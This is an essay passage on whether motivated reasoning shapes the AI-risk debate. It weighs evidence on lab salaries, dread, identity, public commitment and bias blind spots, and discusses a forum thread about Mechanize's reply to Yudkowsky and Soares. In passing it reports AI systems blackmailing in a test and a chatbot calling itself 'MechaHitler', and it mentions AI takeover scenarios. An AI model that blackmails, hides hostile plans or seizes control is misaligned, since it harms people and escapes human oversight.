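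In the October 2026 letter whose confession the first section quoted, Yoshua Bengio mainly asks researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Bengio argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. Bengio acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all staff access to information and resources. Bengio also has a stake in their leaving, since the letter describes LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build safer AI, as short of time and of people like the letter's readers.

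The letter also contains evidence that fits the career charge poorly. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that colleagues stayed because they had accepted that the race would happen and were trying to do their own part as safely as they could, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. Employees who think this way have not persuaded themselves that the risk is low. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon left, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

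Motivated reasoning may still have influenced these people, but through a different belief. Kulveit lists some popular ways for AI builders to justify their work to themselves: it is better if the good guys build it, one has to be close to the work to make it safer, and the risk is not that high. Only the last changes how much weight a person gives the benign model. The other two let a person keep the job while believing that catastrophe is likely. Since people can use any of these beliefs to justify keeping their jobs, a pessimist who points to a moderate's salary has not yet explained why that moderate gives the benign model the weight they do.

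Moderates' best reply is the selection effect described in the first section, which works through departures as well as hiring because people leave when their views change. For example, Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Departures like this raise the average weight that remaining staff give the moderate worldview, even if none of them has changed their mind. Hiring and departures could therefore produce all of the difference between lab staff and outsiders. The lawsuit experiment makes that unlikely, but it doesn't show how much of the difference has other causes.

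### Discomfort

A third explanation, from Kulveit, is that dwelling on the end of everything one values is distressing, which gives people a strong incentive to adopt models that downplay the danger or recast it as something good. This pressure should be greatest for people socially close to AI development, and should grow as the technology gets nearer. People building AI feel an additional tension because they know the arguments about risk but speed up the technology anyway, and they want to think of themselves as good.

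Kulveit's main target is *successionism*, the view that AI should replace humanity or inevitably will, and few moderates hold it. Readers also questioned the method in the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. One objected that a similar story could explain why people believe in AI risk. Another said that claiming an idea spreads because it suits one's opponents is a very old move. Kulveit answered that relieving tension is only one of many reasons why ideas spread, and agreed that belief in AI catastrophe is also a strange and interesting case.

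Experiments provide direct evidence that dread changes what people believe. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 participants saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it leaned left or right. They knew beforehand which direction was dangerous, meaning that a patch leaning that way carried a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer could not affect the shock, and accuracy earned them money, so they had good reason to report what they saw. They correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patches but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones.

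Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task. The table shows how much more accurate participants were on harmless patterns than on threatening ones, so a positive number indicates wishful thinking.

| Task | What participants feared | Participants | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One striped patch | Electric shock | 60 | 4 |
| One striped patch | Losing money | 221 | 17 |
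| Eight patches in a row | Losing money | 426 | 4 |
| Majority colour among 100 dots | Losing money | 407 | 8.5 |
| One striped patch | Losing money (fifth experiment) | 300 | 14 |
| One striped patch | Missing a gain (fifth experiment) | 300 | −5 |

In the fifth experiment, both groups could expect to finish with the same amount of money. One group started with £16 and could lose it in steps, and the other started with nothing and could gain it in steps. Only the first group showed wishful thinking, while the second leaned slightly towards pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory studies found so little wishful thinking because nearly all offered people gains. This also makes Thaler's null result less reassuring for moderates, since Thaler's participants faced no personal threat.

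The gap grew when the evidence was harder to interpret, and evidence about future AI systems is hard to interpret. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patches and about 8 points for the hardest. When the reward for a correct answer in the second experiment rose from £0.10 to £8, people took longer and reported concentrating harder, but the gap stayed at about 17 points. Higher rewards reduced it only in the dot task, and only among people who sometimes counted the dots. Extra effort helped when it produced better evidence, which is often unavailable in arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

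The effect on belief was small, however. Participants in the shock experiment also stated how confident they were in each answer. Half of the patches were dangerous, and participants' average belief that they had seen a dangerous one was 48.6%, so dread lowered it by about 1.4 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.06 in odds. Moving someone from a 3% weight on the benign model to 30% would take about 46 shifts of that size, all in the same direction. The experiments with money mostly produced larger gaps but did not measure confidence, so the true number could be much lower.

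A greater threat did not clearly produce a greater bias. Participants reported more anxiety when they could lose £5 at a time than when they could lose £0.10 (4.15 against 3.39 on a five-point scale), but the difference in wishful thinking was too small to distinguish from chance. A pessimist therefore can't assume that extinction, as the worst threat, produces the strongest denial.

Most participants leaned towards the comforting answer, but some leaned the other way. In the later experiments, a person's tendency in one half of the trials predicted their tendency in the other half fairly well. Someone who knew only that a moderate was afraid therefore could not tell whether that moderate tended towards comforting answers or away from them.

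Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness with a genetic test, is a closer parallel to living with a fear for decades than an eight-second wait for a shock. Engelmann and colleagues cite research showing that people at risk of the disease tend to be optimistic about their chances and reluctant to take the test. They add that such findings can't show whether fear caused the optimism, because researchers didn't vary how afraid people were. The AI debate has the same problem, and it also lacks an equivalent test that nervous people could take or refuse.

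The most common reply from moderates is that their beliefs are not comforting. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20% believes their family faces something like the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette. If they had wanted to feel better, they could have put the risk near zero, as many people do.

This reply works well against the idea that moderates simply believe what they like. It is weaker against Kunda's account, in which people move towards a welcome conclusion only as far as they can justify. Someone who has read the case for catastrophe carefully may find that they can't defend a probability of 1% but can defend 20%. If their honest estimate would have been 90%, then 20% is still a great relief, because it lets them keep planning for retirement.

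Discomfort doesn't always make people hopeful, though. A commenter on Kulveit's post compared AI catastrophe with death, which people cope with by avoiding the subject, finding meaning in it, or accepting it as inevitable and getting on with life. The commenter expected acceptance to be the most common response to AI. Engelmann and colleagues likewise discuss *defensive pessimism*, which means expecting the worst to avoid disappointment. Participants who reported more of it showed somewhat less wishful thinking, at least among those who had found the instructions easy to follow. Being 98% sure of doom lets a person stop wondering, as does being sure that all will be well. Moderates stay uncertain, which makes their position an odd choice for someone who mainly wants to feel less anxious.

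## The charge against pessimists: identity, public commitment and drama

Pessimists accused of motivated reasoning often reply that they would be delighted to be wrong. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this depends on how they turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone said in 2022 that catastrophe was 95% likely. If a researcher then makes AI safe with a method nobody could have foreseen, the forecast was still reasonable at the time, and the forecaster can celebrate. But if someone finds a mistake in the original argument that a careful reader could have spotted in 2022, the forecaster must accept that they reasoned badly about something they care about deeply. They might resist that discovery even though it is good news for everyone.

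### Identity

Violet Hour expects such a discovery to be most painful for people who pride themselves on thinking well or on belonging to an unusually clear-sighted community. If the benign model deserved 30% rather than 3%, their projects might have mattered less, and their community might have achieved less, than they thought.

A community that prizes facing hard truths can add to this pressure by treating moderation as cowardice. Yudkowsky describes a similar pressure in *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay about growing up convinced that technology was good. He despised people who took a middle position on its risks, so becoming more cautious felt like joining them. The pressure kept him optimistic at that age. Among pessimists with the same contempt for compromise, it would discourage optimism, and a member who raised their weight on the benign model from 3% to 30% would seem cowardly.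 Nobody has measured how often pessimists treat each other this way.

Psychologists have measured how an audience affects people's opinions. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their thoughts and opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some participants anonymity and told the others that they would have to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views.

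People who wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale of liberalism if they had no audience, 5.5 if they expected a liberal and 4.4 if they expected a conservative. Much of the shift disappeared when the researchers controlled for the thoughts participants had listed, which suggests that many had actually come to see the issue partly from the other person's point of view. People who gave their opinions first, without time to think, barely shifted. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that some people return to their earlier views once the audience has gone, while others move unconsciously towards what they take to be the social centre of gravity.

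A newcomer who spends months working out how to justify a view to pessimistic friends could therefore become more pessimistic without deciding to agree with them, and one who works at an AI company full of moderates could become more moderate in the same way.

A belief is also harder to revise when it is part of a worldview. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel describes reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, alongside writers who think of AI as a normal technology that society can adapt to. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument. This time, Samuel found each side convincing while reading it but struggled to consider both at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Samuel concluded that the two sides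 were worldviews, in which assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence support one another and can hide a flaw in one of them.

Samuel's title refers only to the pessimists, but the description fits both sides. The description also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on motive. A pessimist who has looked at the rabbit for fifteen years may give the benign model 3% because they can no longer see the duck, regardless of what they want to be true.

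Some people who take AI risk seriously suspect pessimists of motivated reasoning. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) considers the danger important but is uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. This is partly because selection effects shape which arguments people discover and pass on, and partly because the arguments rely on long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts. Sempere (2025) added on social media that some people "really really want" particular accounts of how AI could cause disaster to be right, and bend the evidence to fit. The post names nobody and gives no examples.

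Pessimists can reply that moderates have identities to protect too, such as being the sensible person in the room. Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists reason worse than others, and notes that people also have plenty of incentives to believe something rosier. The culture that admires facing hard truths also admires admitting errors. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky argues that admitting one huge mistake is far better than admitting a series of little ones. If his readers live up to that, a pessimist who found the flaw in the case for doom would gain their respect.

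### Public commitment

In Ng's account, described in the first section, attention and praise make people's warnings more extreme, and the wish to stay consistent then keeps some of them moving in the same direction. That wish could also keep a person's view fixed. Someone whose estimate has stood at 95% for ten years may be defending their record, but they have not grown more alarmist in the way Ng describes.

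Ng cautions against guessing at other people's motives, but finds that knowing them helps him empathise with people and predict what they will do. In The Batch, he encourages people to state their motives openly and gives his own as strong support for the AI community and open-source software. Ng believes that exaggerated fears have led governments towards rules that would burden open-source developers, so he too has an interest in the argument's outcome.

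The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues offers some evidence on consistency, because half of the participants listed their thoughts only after committing to an opinion. Coders scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1, while one torn between disgust at terrible crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. Higher scores went to participants who worked out how such considerations fitted together.

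| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts listed before giving an opinion | Complexity of thoughts listed after giving an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to defend an opinion changed how people thought afterwards, while giving one anonymously made no real difference. People who had not yet taken a position, and did not know what the other person believed, prepared by anticipating objections. Those who had already taken a position concentrated on reasons they were right.

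If this carries over to AI, expecting hard questions will make researchers think more carefully while they are still forming a view, but will make them more defensive once they have published a numerical estimate. The lawsuit experiment likewise found less bias among people who read the case file before they had a side.

The experiment doesn't show that commitment makes opinions more extreme, because participants gave their opinions before they listed their thoughts. The fall in complexity was small, between 0.17 and 0.32 points. On a separate measure, thoughts became clearly more one-sided only among participants expecting a liberal. Participants were also defending an opinion they had held in public for a few minutes rather than a life's work. Those who scored high on a test of dogmatism were no more prone than others to become defensive after committing themselves, so a pessimist's rigid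 manner is a poor guide to whether they are protecting their record.

Tetlock's later research on political forecasters, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is closer to the AI debate. Experts whose predictions had failed often kept the theories behind those predictions. They argued that they had almost been right, that the event was merely late, or that something unforeseeable had intervened. They also lowered their confidence in their theories by less than their own earlier statements implied they should. Such excuses are sometimes true, but if one is always available, a theory can survive a long run of failed predictions.

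Even mild defensiveness adds up. Suppose a pessimist gives the benign model a 3% probability, and then five research results appear, each of which should double its odds. The pessimist should end up at about 50%. If they find some fault with every result and multiply the odds by only 1.2 each time, they will end up at about 7%. Because they moved towards the benign model each time, they may sincerely feel that they have kept an open mind.

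Moderates have public records too, so the same experiments apply to them. Carlsmith later raised his first published estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, was publicly dismissive of AI risk, then came to take it seriously and analysed in writing why he had been dismissive. So people can overcome a public commitment, although two examples don't show how often they do. Both also moved towards greater concern, the direction in which Ng expects attention and praise to push people.

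It is hard to tell from published numbers whether pessimists are growing more alarmist. Soares put the risk above 90% in 2022 and later told Samuel it was "above 95 percent". The higher figure could be a small step in the escalation Ng describes, a response to new evidence, or the same belief expressed in different words.

A steady estimate is not evidence of defensiveness either, because high estimates are hard to move. In the two-worldview example, evidence that doubles the odds on the benign model lowers a moderate's estimate of catastrophe from 72% to 57%, but a pessimist's only from 95% to 93%. Both have updated correctly, but an audience that sees only the totals will think the pessimist ignored the evidence.

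### Drama

The charge that pessimists are drawn to drama appears most often in the press. Watkins (2025), in the New Statesman article *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, attributes Yudkowsky's message to an ancient obsession with death and a modern fear of a technological god. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues more broadly that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began because its core assumptions are vague, their worldviews fill the gaps, and the turmoil around AI offers opportunities to exploit. The argument applies as much to promises of universal abundance as to warnings of extinction.

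People who make this charge can appeal to *negativity bias*, the tendency for bad things to attract more attention and carry more weight than equally good ones. This bias helps explain why frightening forecasts spread. It explains less well why pessimists believe them, because a person can fixate on a threat and still underestimate it. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, most participants leaned towards the comforting answer when they had something to lose.

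In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified a more specific problem, which he called *good-story bias*. People's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, so they may overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. A superintelligence that hides its plans and then strikes makes a better story than twenty years in which engineers fix faults and regulators revise their standards, although the latter may be how a benign model would play out.

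But Bostrom's own example was a catastrophe that would make a dull film. Films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and nobody fighting back, though this may be more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots. Companies and governments could also hand decisions to AI systems one by one until people could no longer take back control, which would make a poor film too. Correcting for good-story bias therefore makes undramatic disasters more credible, as well as undramatic safe outcomes.

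Correcting for good-story bias lowers a pessimist's estimate more when the estimate rests mainly on dramatic scenarios. Suppose someone gives 60% to a dramatic takeover, 10% to a dull catastrophe and 30% to a dull but safe future, for a total risk of 70%. If the bias has doubled the weight of the takeover relative to the other two, removing it lowers the total to 57%. If they had instead given 20% to the takeover and 50% to the dull catastrophe, the same correction would lower the total only from 70% to 67%.

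A disaster that can still be averted makes a more satisfying story than near-certain doom. The Social Science Research Council describes a common pattern in religious and technological stories of apocalypse. A crisis leads to a last-minute rescue, as when scientists divert an asteroid, and then to a perfect age that rewards the believers. Ng similarly notes that people who warn of danger can play the saviour by promising that their own AI will be safe or that their law will protect everyone. A saviour needs a reasonable chance of success, so the moderate's forecast, in which the danger is grave but good work may avert it, suits that role better than a 95% chance of failure.

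The most detailed evidence for the charge concerns one person, Yudkowsky. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky expected until at least 1999, when he was about 20, that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would cause human extinction by default. He later thought his own team had a substantial chance of building human-level AI before 2010.

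Reflecting later on the post, Garfinkel acknowledged that he had chosen the examples that came to mind most readily, and dropped any claim that they were representative. Critics objected that predictions Yudkowsky made when he was very young should count for little, and Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel replied that few people that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it.

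The pattern of failed predictions may be real without being caused by motivated reasoning. Someone who is simply overconfident would make the same predictions, whether or not they enjoyed the drama. Dramatic predictions also help writers become famous. A young writer who had predicted moderate progress in nanotechnology would have attracted fewer readers, and nobody would now be examining his old forecasts.

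### Pessimists who once wanted AI as soon as possible

Pessimists also draw their best-known reply from Yudkowsky's history. When he was nine, he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that answered the predictions of famine and exhausted resources common in the 1960s and 1970s, and he came to associate science with hope and ignorance with despair. From 1996 to 2000, he wanted someone to build a superintelligence of any kind, by any method, as fast as possible. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates his change of mind to roughly 2000–2003. He told Samuel that he still considers superintelligence desirable if people can align it, because humanity has no other way to settle the galaxies. His pessimism therefore went against his hopes, while wishful thinking usually supports them.

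Yudkowsky's own account complicates this reply, because it also describes him defending a public position. By 2001 he had begun to doubt that a superintelligence would automatically be good. He admitted a 10% chance of having been wrong, then 20%, and each time he repaired his arguments enough to keep most of his plans. He partly blames an instinct to preserve any position one has argued for in public. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he had carefully avoided updating for six years. The kind of commitment that delayed his move towards pessimism could just as well delay a move away from it.

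He already saw a threat of human extinction before he came to think AI was dangerous. In 1997 or 1998, he heard other enthusiasts claim that defending against nanotechnology would be easy, and realised that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. He concluded that he must have "flinched away from the thought of human extinction" because he was too attached to the technology's benefits. He then decided that AI had to come first, to deal with the threat. When he later changed his mind about AI, he saw the danger in a different technology, but he was still trying to save the world. This is good evidence that he didn't want AI to be dangerous, but weaker evidence against a taste for high stakes, because he believed the stakes were high both before and after.

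He also changed his mind early, by about 2003, before he had made most of the public statements that might now tie him to the view he has defended ever since. His wishes at 20 are weak evidence of what he would find hard to give up after two decades of warnings.

According to Herd, most pessimists are technology enthusiasts, and many expect successful AI to spare them and their families from disease and death. Herd reports being strongly tempted to overrate arguments that AI is safe so as to be able to say "let's build it!", and judges that, on average, motives bias people more towards optimism than towards pessimism. This is an insider's impression, and nobody has surveyed pessimists on the question. But outsiders who picture pessimists as people who dislike technology tend to miss the motive Herd describes.

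Pessimists can also point to the ways their belief harms them. Garfinkel, although a critic, thinks that believing they will probably die soon is bad for a large share of people, and that being known for this belief is damaging. A newcomer who wanted only comfort or status could find both more easily elsewhere.

The drawbacks of believing in doom are better evidence about why people became pessimists than about why they remain so. Suppose someone has left a promising career, stopped saving for retirement and argued with their family because they expect catastrophe. Giving the benign model a 30% probability now would not bring those years back, and they might have to accept that some of the sacrifice was unnecessary. They may also have replaced their sceptical friends with people who share their view, so outsiders' disapproval hurts less and changing their mind would put more friendships at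 risk.

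## What happens when each side accuses the other

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate software engineering and, in the long run, all valuable work. When a reader reposted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion turned almost immediately from whether AI will kill everyone to who had a financial incentive to hold which views.

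### From arguments to salaries

In their essay, Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence, and a theory that nobody could test before superintelligence arrives. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour in current AI systems, including blackmail in a test and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, and that chatbots rarely show them. They compare suspecting friendly AI systems of hiding hostile goals to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone. They argue that such a suspicion could be right but needs specific evidence.

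They also reject the book's analogy between training an AI and evolution. Natural selection can shape an animal's motives only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so they think it is more like raising a child, whose values are fairly predictable from the surrounding culture. They don't accept that developers will get only one try, because they expect a long stage in which AI systems are hard to control but unable to defeat humanity, roughly like Microsoft today.

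Nick Laing, who replied first, called these arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith because the authors' business was to speed up AI. Laing would have taken them more seriously from researchers or philosophers who didn't run such a company.

Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged the reposting, answered that the same logic applied to the other side. According to Bouchard, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and it would probably lose its donations if the two announced that the risk of extinction was very low. Bouchard later said the example was meant to show how easy such charges are to make, and that nobody could know whether money had influenced either man.

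Other readers argued against the charge. A former MIRI intern, who had earned close to Soares's salary there, pointed out that OpenAI starts researchers on its preparedness team at $310,000 to $460,000 plus equity, and added that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Jan Kulveit thought Yudkowsky and Soares's knowledge of AI would be worth more than $1 million a year to an employer, and probably tens of millions if they worked on making AI more capable. Two readers called Kulveit's figures close to nonsense or very strange. Another observed that all these salaries are very high for work usually considered altruistic, and that people with strong views on either side of the AI debate earn far more than people with strong views about malaria.

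One commenter said a donor had deliberately removed Yudkowsky's financial incentive by making him rich enough to declare AI safe and shut down MIRI. The commenter at first thought this explained his salary. Yudkowsky corrected the details, saying he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would have savings to fall back on and feel freer to speak or change his mind.

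He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice and still had a job. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for an effort to build advanced AI quickly, that alignment might need work. In the early 2020s he announced that technical alignment research would not be finished in time, and MIRI mostly shifted to warning the world. This is decent evidence that his funders tolerate changes of direction. But both times MIRI became more worried, and Bouchard's example was about what donors would do if it became less worried.

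Barnett also defended himself. He had expressed scepticism about AI risk in hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023 and, as far as he remembered, had not planned to start an AI company until shortly before he did. If he had been reasoning from self-interest, he wrote, he could have kept quiet. He thought that people's views depended far more on their social circle than on money, and that the idea of money having meaningfully influenced Yudkowsky's views was very weak. A reader replied that this answered a charge of lying rather than one of self-deception, because people may make real sacrifices to keep deceiving themselves.

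### Why the exchange stalled

The incentives were real, but nobody measured them. The strength of a financial motive depends on the difference between what a person earns while holding a belief and what they would earn if they gave it up. If Yudkowsky's salary was $600,000, the commenters' guesses about what he could earn outside MIRI imply financial motives of very different strengths.

| What Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere | Whose guess | What he gains each year by staying |
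| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or nothing | Bouchard, as an illustration | Up to $600,000 |
| About $600,000 | Barnett | Nothing |
| More than $1 million | Kulveit | A loss of more than $400,000 |
| Tens of millions, making AI more capable | Kulveit | A loss of more than $9 million |

So the commenters disagreed even about which view his financial incentives favored. He might not have to leave, either. The former intern thought donors who shared his worldview would keep funding him if he decided extinction was unlikely and switched to a subtler problem in alignment.

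The founders' incentive is just as hard to estimate. One commenter suggested measuring it by welfare, on the common assumption that welfare rises with the logarithm of what a person can spend. Suppose a founder has a 1% chance of earning 100 times a normal income and otherwise earns a normal one. The gamble about doubles their average income, but a guaranteed doubling would add about 15 times as much to their welfare. A small chance of becoming a billionaire could therefore be a weaker motive than a secure salary, unless the founder wants wealth or influence for its own sake.

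No one who made a charge said what would count against it. Laing didn't say what sort of record would have cleared Barnett, and neither did the reader who set aside Barnett's history of earlier posts. Bouchard first cited the age of Yudkowsky's core views, which dated from about 2005, as a sign that he had ignored the success of modern AI methods, and later as evidence that money had not formed them. Both could be right, because an income can sustain a belief it didn't create. But then the same history fits both the charge and the defence. Barnett and colleagues had complained that the theory of doom could accommodate any observation, and the charges in the comments had the same fault.

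The discussion then moved further from the essay. One participant was willing to bet $10,000 that Anthropic would not pay, say, $3 billion for Yudkowsky and Soares to endorse its latest model, but the two sides never agreed on terms. A moderator objected to the insults. Bouchard regretted that only one comment so far had addressed the essay's substance, while a great many were about money.

Laing still thought motives were worth discussing, since money and power have probably shaped AI development more than careful reasoning has. That may well be true of the industry, but it doesn't help a reader much in deciding whether Barnett is right about evolution.

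### The bias blind spot

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the term in 2002, after finding that students and airport travellers generally thought they were less prone to various biases than other people.

In one experiment, students compared themselves with their peers on several personal qualities, and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then explained that people tend to flatter themselves this way, and asked the students how accurate their own ratings had been. Only about a quarter of those who had rated themselves above average admitted that they might have been too generous. Most insisted that they had been objective, and a few thought they had been too modest.

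In a 2007 review, Pronin traced the blind spot to three sources. The simplest is that people want to think well of themselves and regard bias as a fault.

Another source is *introspection*. People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, but they judge others by what those others do and stand to gain. Because bias is mostly unconscious, they don't find it in their own thoughts. A moderate at an AI company who looks for the influence of their salary finds only the arguments for their view, while a pessimist judging them notices the salary. Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) tested whether the blind spot arose just because people can't see others' thoughts. It persisted even when observers were told what the person they were judging had been thinking. People stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after reading about how much thinking is unconscious.

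The remaining source is *naive realism*, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. People with this conviction expect other reasonable people to agree once they have the facts, and assume that anyone who still disagrees is either badly informed or unable to reason properly. A moderate and a pessimist who have read all the same papers can hardly call each other uninformed, so bias becomes the natural explanation. Experts may therefore accuse each other of bias more readily than beginners do.

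Being clever doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

Accusations of bias also provoke more accusations. In experiments published in 2008, Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and that seeing an opponent as biased made them respond more aggressively. Their aggression then made them look more biased to others, and less worth cooperating with. Kennedy and Pronin called this a conflict spiral.

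If people see bias in their opponents whether or not it is there, their impression of bias is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist would see motivated reasoning in 90% of the moderates who engage in it and in 70% of those who don't. If the pessimist initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular moderate engages in it, seeing it in that moderate should raise the estimate only to about 56%. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has analysed when it is fair to discount an opponent for bias, given that one might be biased too.

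### What people disagree about when they give reasons

One heated thread is weak evidence of how often people make these charges. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) give a broader picture in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to extract guests' reasoning from long interviews released on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

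Guests reached 209 conclusions about whether AI could cause extinction or a similar catastrophe, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Some of the optimists dismiss the danger entirely, so this disagreement is wider than the one between moderates and pessimists.

Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments on each side by mechanism. In 6 of the 115 chains of argument listed on the pessimistic side, the mechanism was complacency or denial delaying work on safety, partly because researchers and institutions avoid unsettling thoughts. Even 6 may overcount motivated reasoning, because the group also includes people who fail to grasp the danger. On the optimistic side, 1 of 101 chains attributed talk of existential risk to status anxiety among men who are used to being the smartest person around and feel threatened by a smarter machine. Two more blamed a century of films and novels about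 robot takeovers, but that influence need not involve motivated reasoning, since people can absorb a story without wanting it to be true.

The researchers compared optimistic and pessimistic chains pair by pair to find the *root* disagreements between the two sides, meaning those that settling some other point would not resolve. The table compares the topics of the speakers' premises with the topics of their root disagreements.

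| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What a word means | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Claims about causes and forecasts account for two-thirds of the root disagreements. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable. The analysis reduces seven clashes between them to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of technological countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

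The investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky have two root disagreements, one of which is about whether arguments for extinction can be tested at all. The main complaint in the Mechanize essay is also about testability.

People probably suspect each other of motivated reasoning more often than the podcast shows. Guests talk to a host rather than to an opponent, and an accusation that would seem normal in a comment thread can sound petty in a three-hour interview. Koçak and colleagues also study the reasons people give, which may not be their actual reasons for holding a view. Forecasts and claims about causes are hard to check, so what people want to be true could easily influence them. The analysis therefore doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, but it suggests that settling the question of motive would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

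### Accusations of strategy

Four of the optimistic chains include a related accusation that worries about doom get in the way of progress and that people can use the fear to control regulation. This charge is common in politics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require outside testing of the most advanced AI models and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies bending regulation to serve their own interests.

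This is a charge of strategy, and it doesn't depend on what Amodei believes. He could have an honest and well-reasoned fear of AI and still favour rules that a large company can afford more easily than a start-up, or he could have talked himself into that fear and proposed rules that would hurt Anthropic. Testing Sacks's claim would mean working out who would bear the costs of the plan and who would gain from it. That would help little in deciding how much weight to give the benign model.

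### When a bias argument is worth making

Alexander thinks most bias arguments do more harm than good. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), he points out that anyone can find a bias to explain any opinion. He could be accused of a conservative bias as a well-off straight white man, or of a liberal bias as an atheist Jewish psychiatrist living near San Francisco. People are also biased in judging which biases matter. When supporters of Israel and of the Palestinians watched the same video, which its makers had tried to keep neutral, each group thought it favoured the other.

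It is also unclear whether having a stake should make someone less credible. A tobacco executive has a stake in whether cigarettes are dangerous, and few people would trust one over a scientist. But a Jew in medieval England had an even greater stake in whether the king should expel the Jews, and discounting that person's arguments would be perverse. People with a stake often know more. An employee of an AI company has a salary to protect but has also seen how its newest models behave. Alexander admits he has no clear rule for such cases and expects people to choose whichever principle favours their side.

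Even when an accusation of motivated reasoning is correct, the accused can do little useful in response. Alexander imagines being told that he holds an opinion only because of his upbringing, then examining the opinion and finding that it still seems right. He could drop it anyway, keep it and feel guilty, or accuse the other person in return, but none of these would bring anyone closer to the truth. In the forum thread, people responded by accusing the other side in return.

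He allows exceptions in public debate, where a bias is worth pointing out if it comes as *surprising information*, such as when the company selling a drug also ran the study showing that it works. Laing's remark about Mechanize hardly met this standard, because the essay appeared on the company's own website and opened by saying that critics thought its work would destroy the world. MIRI's salaries did surprise some readers, including Laing, who conceded that Bouchard had a fair point but still thought the incentive to start an AI company was stronger.

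Another exception is for a bias that someone has measured. Alexander's example is a finding that 90% of social scientists are registered Democrats. Such a finding would be better than trading anecdotes, but a selection effect could explain the whole figure. A count of how many AI safety researchers work at the leading companies would have the same weakness.

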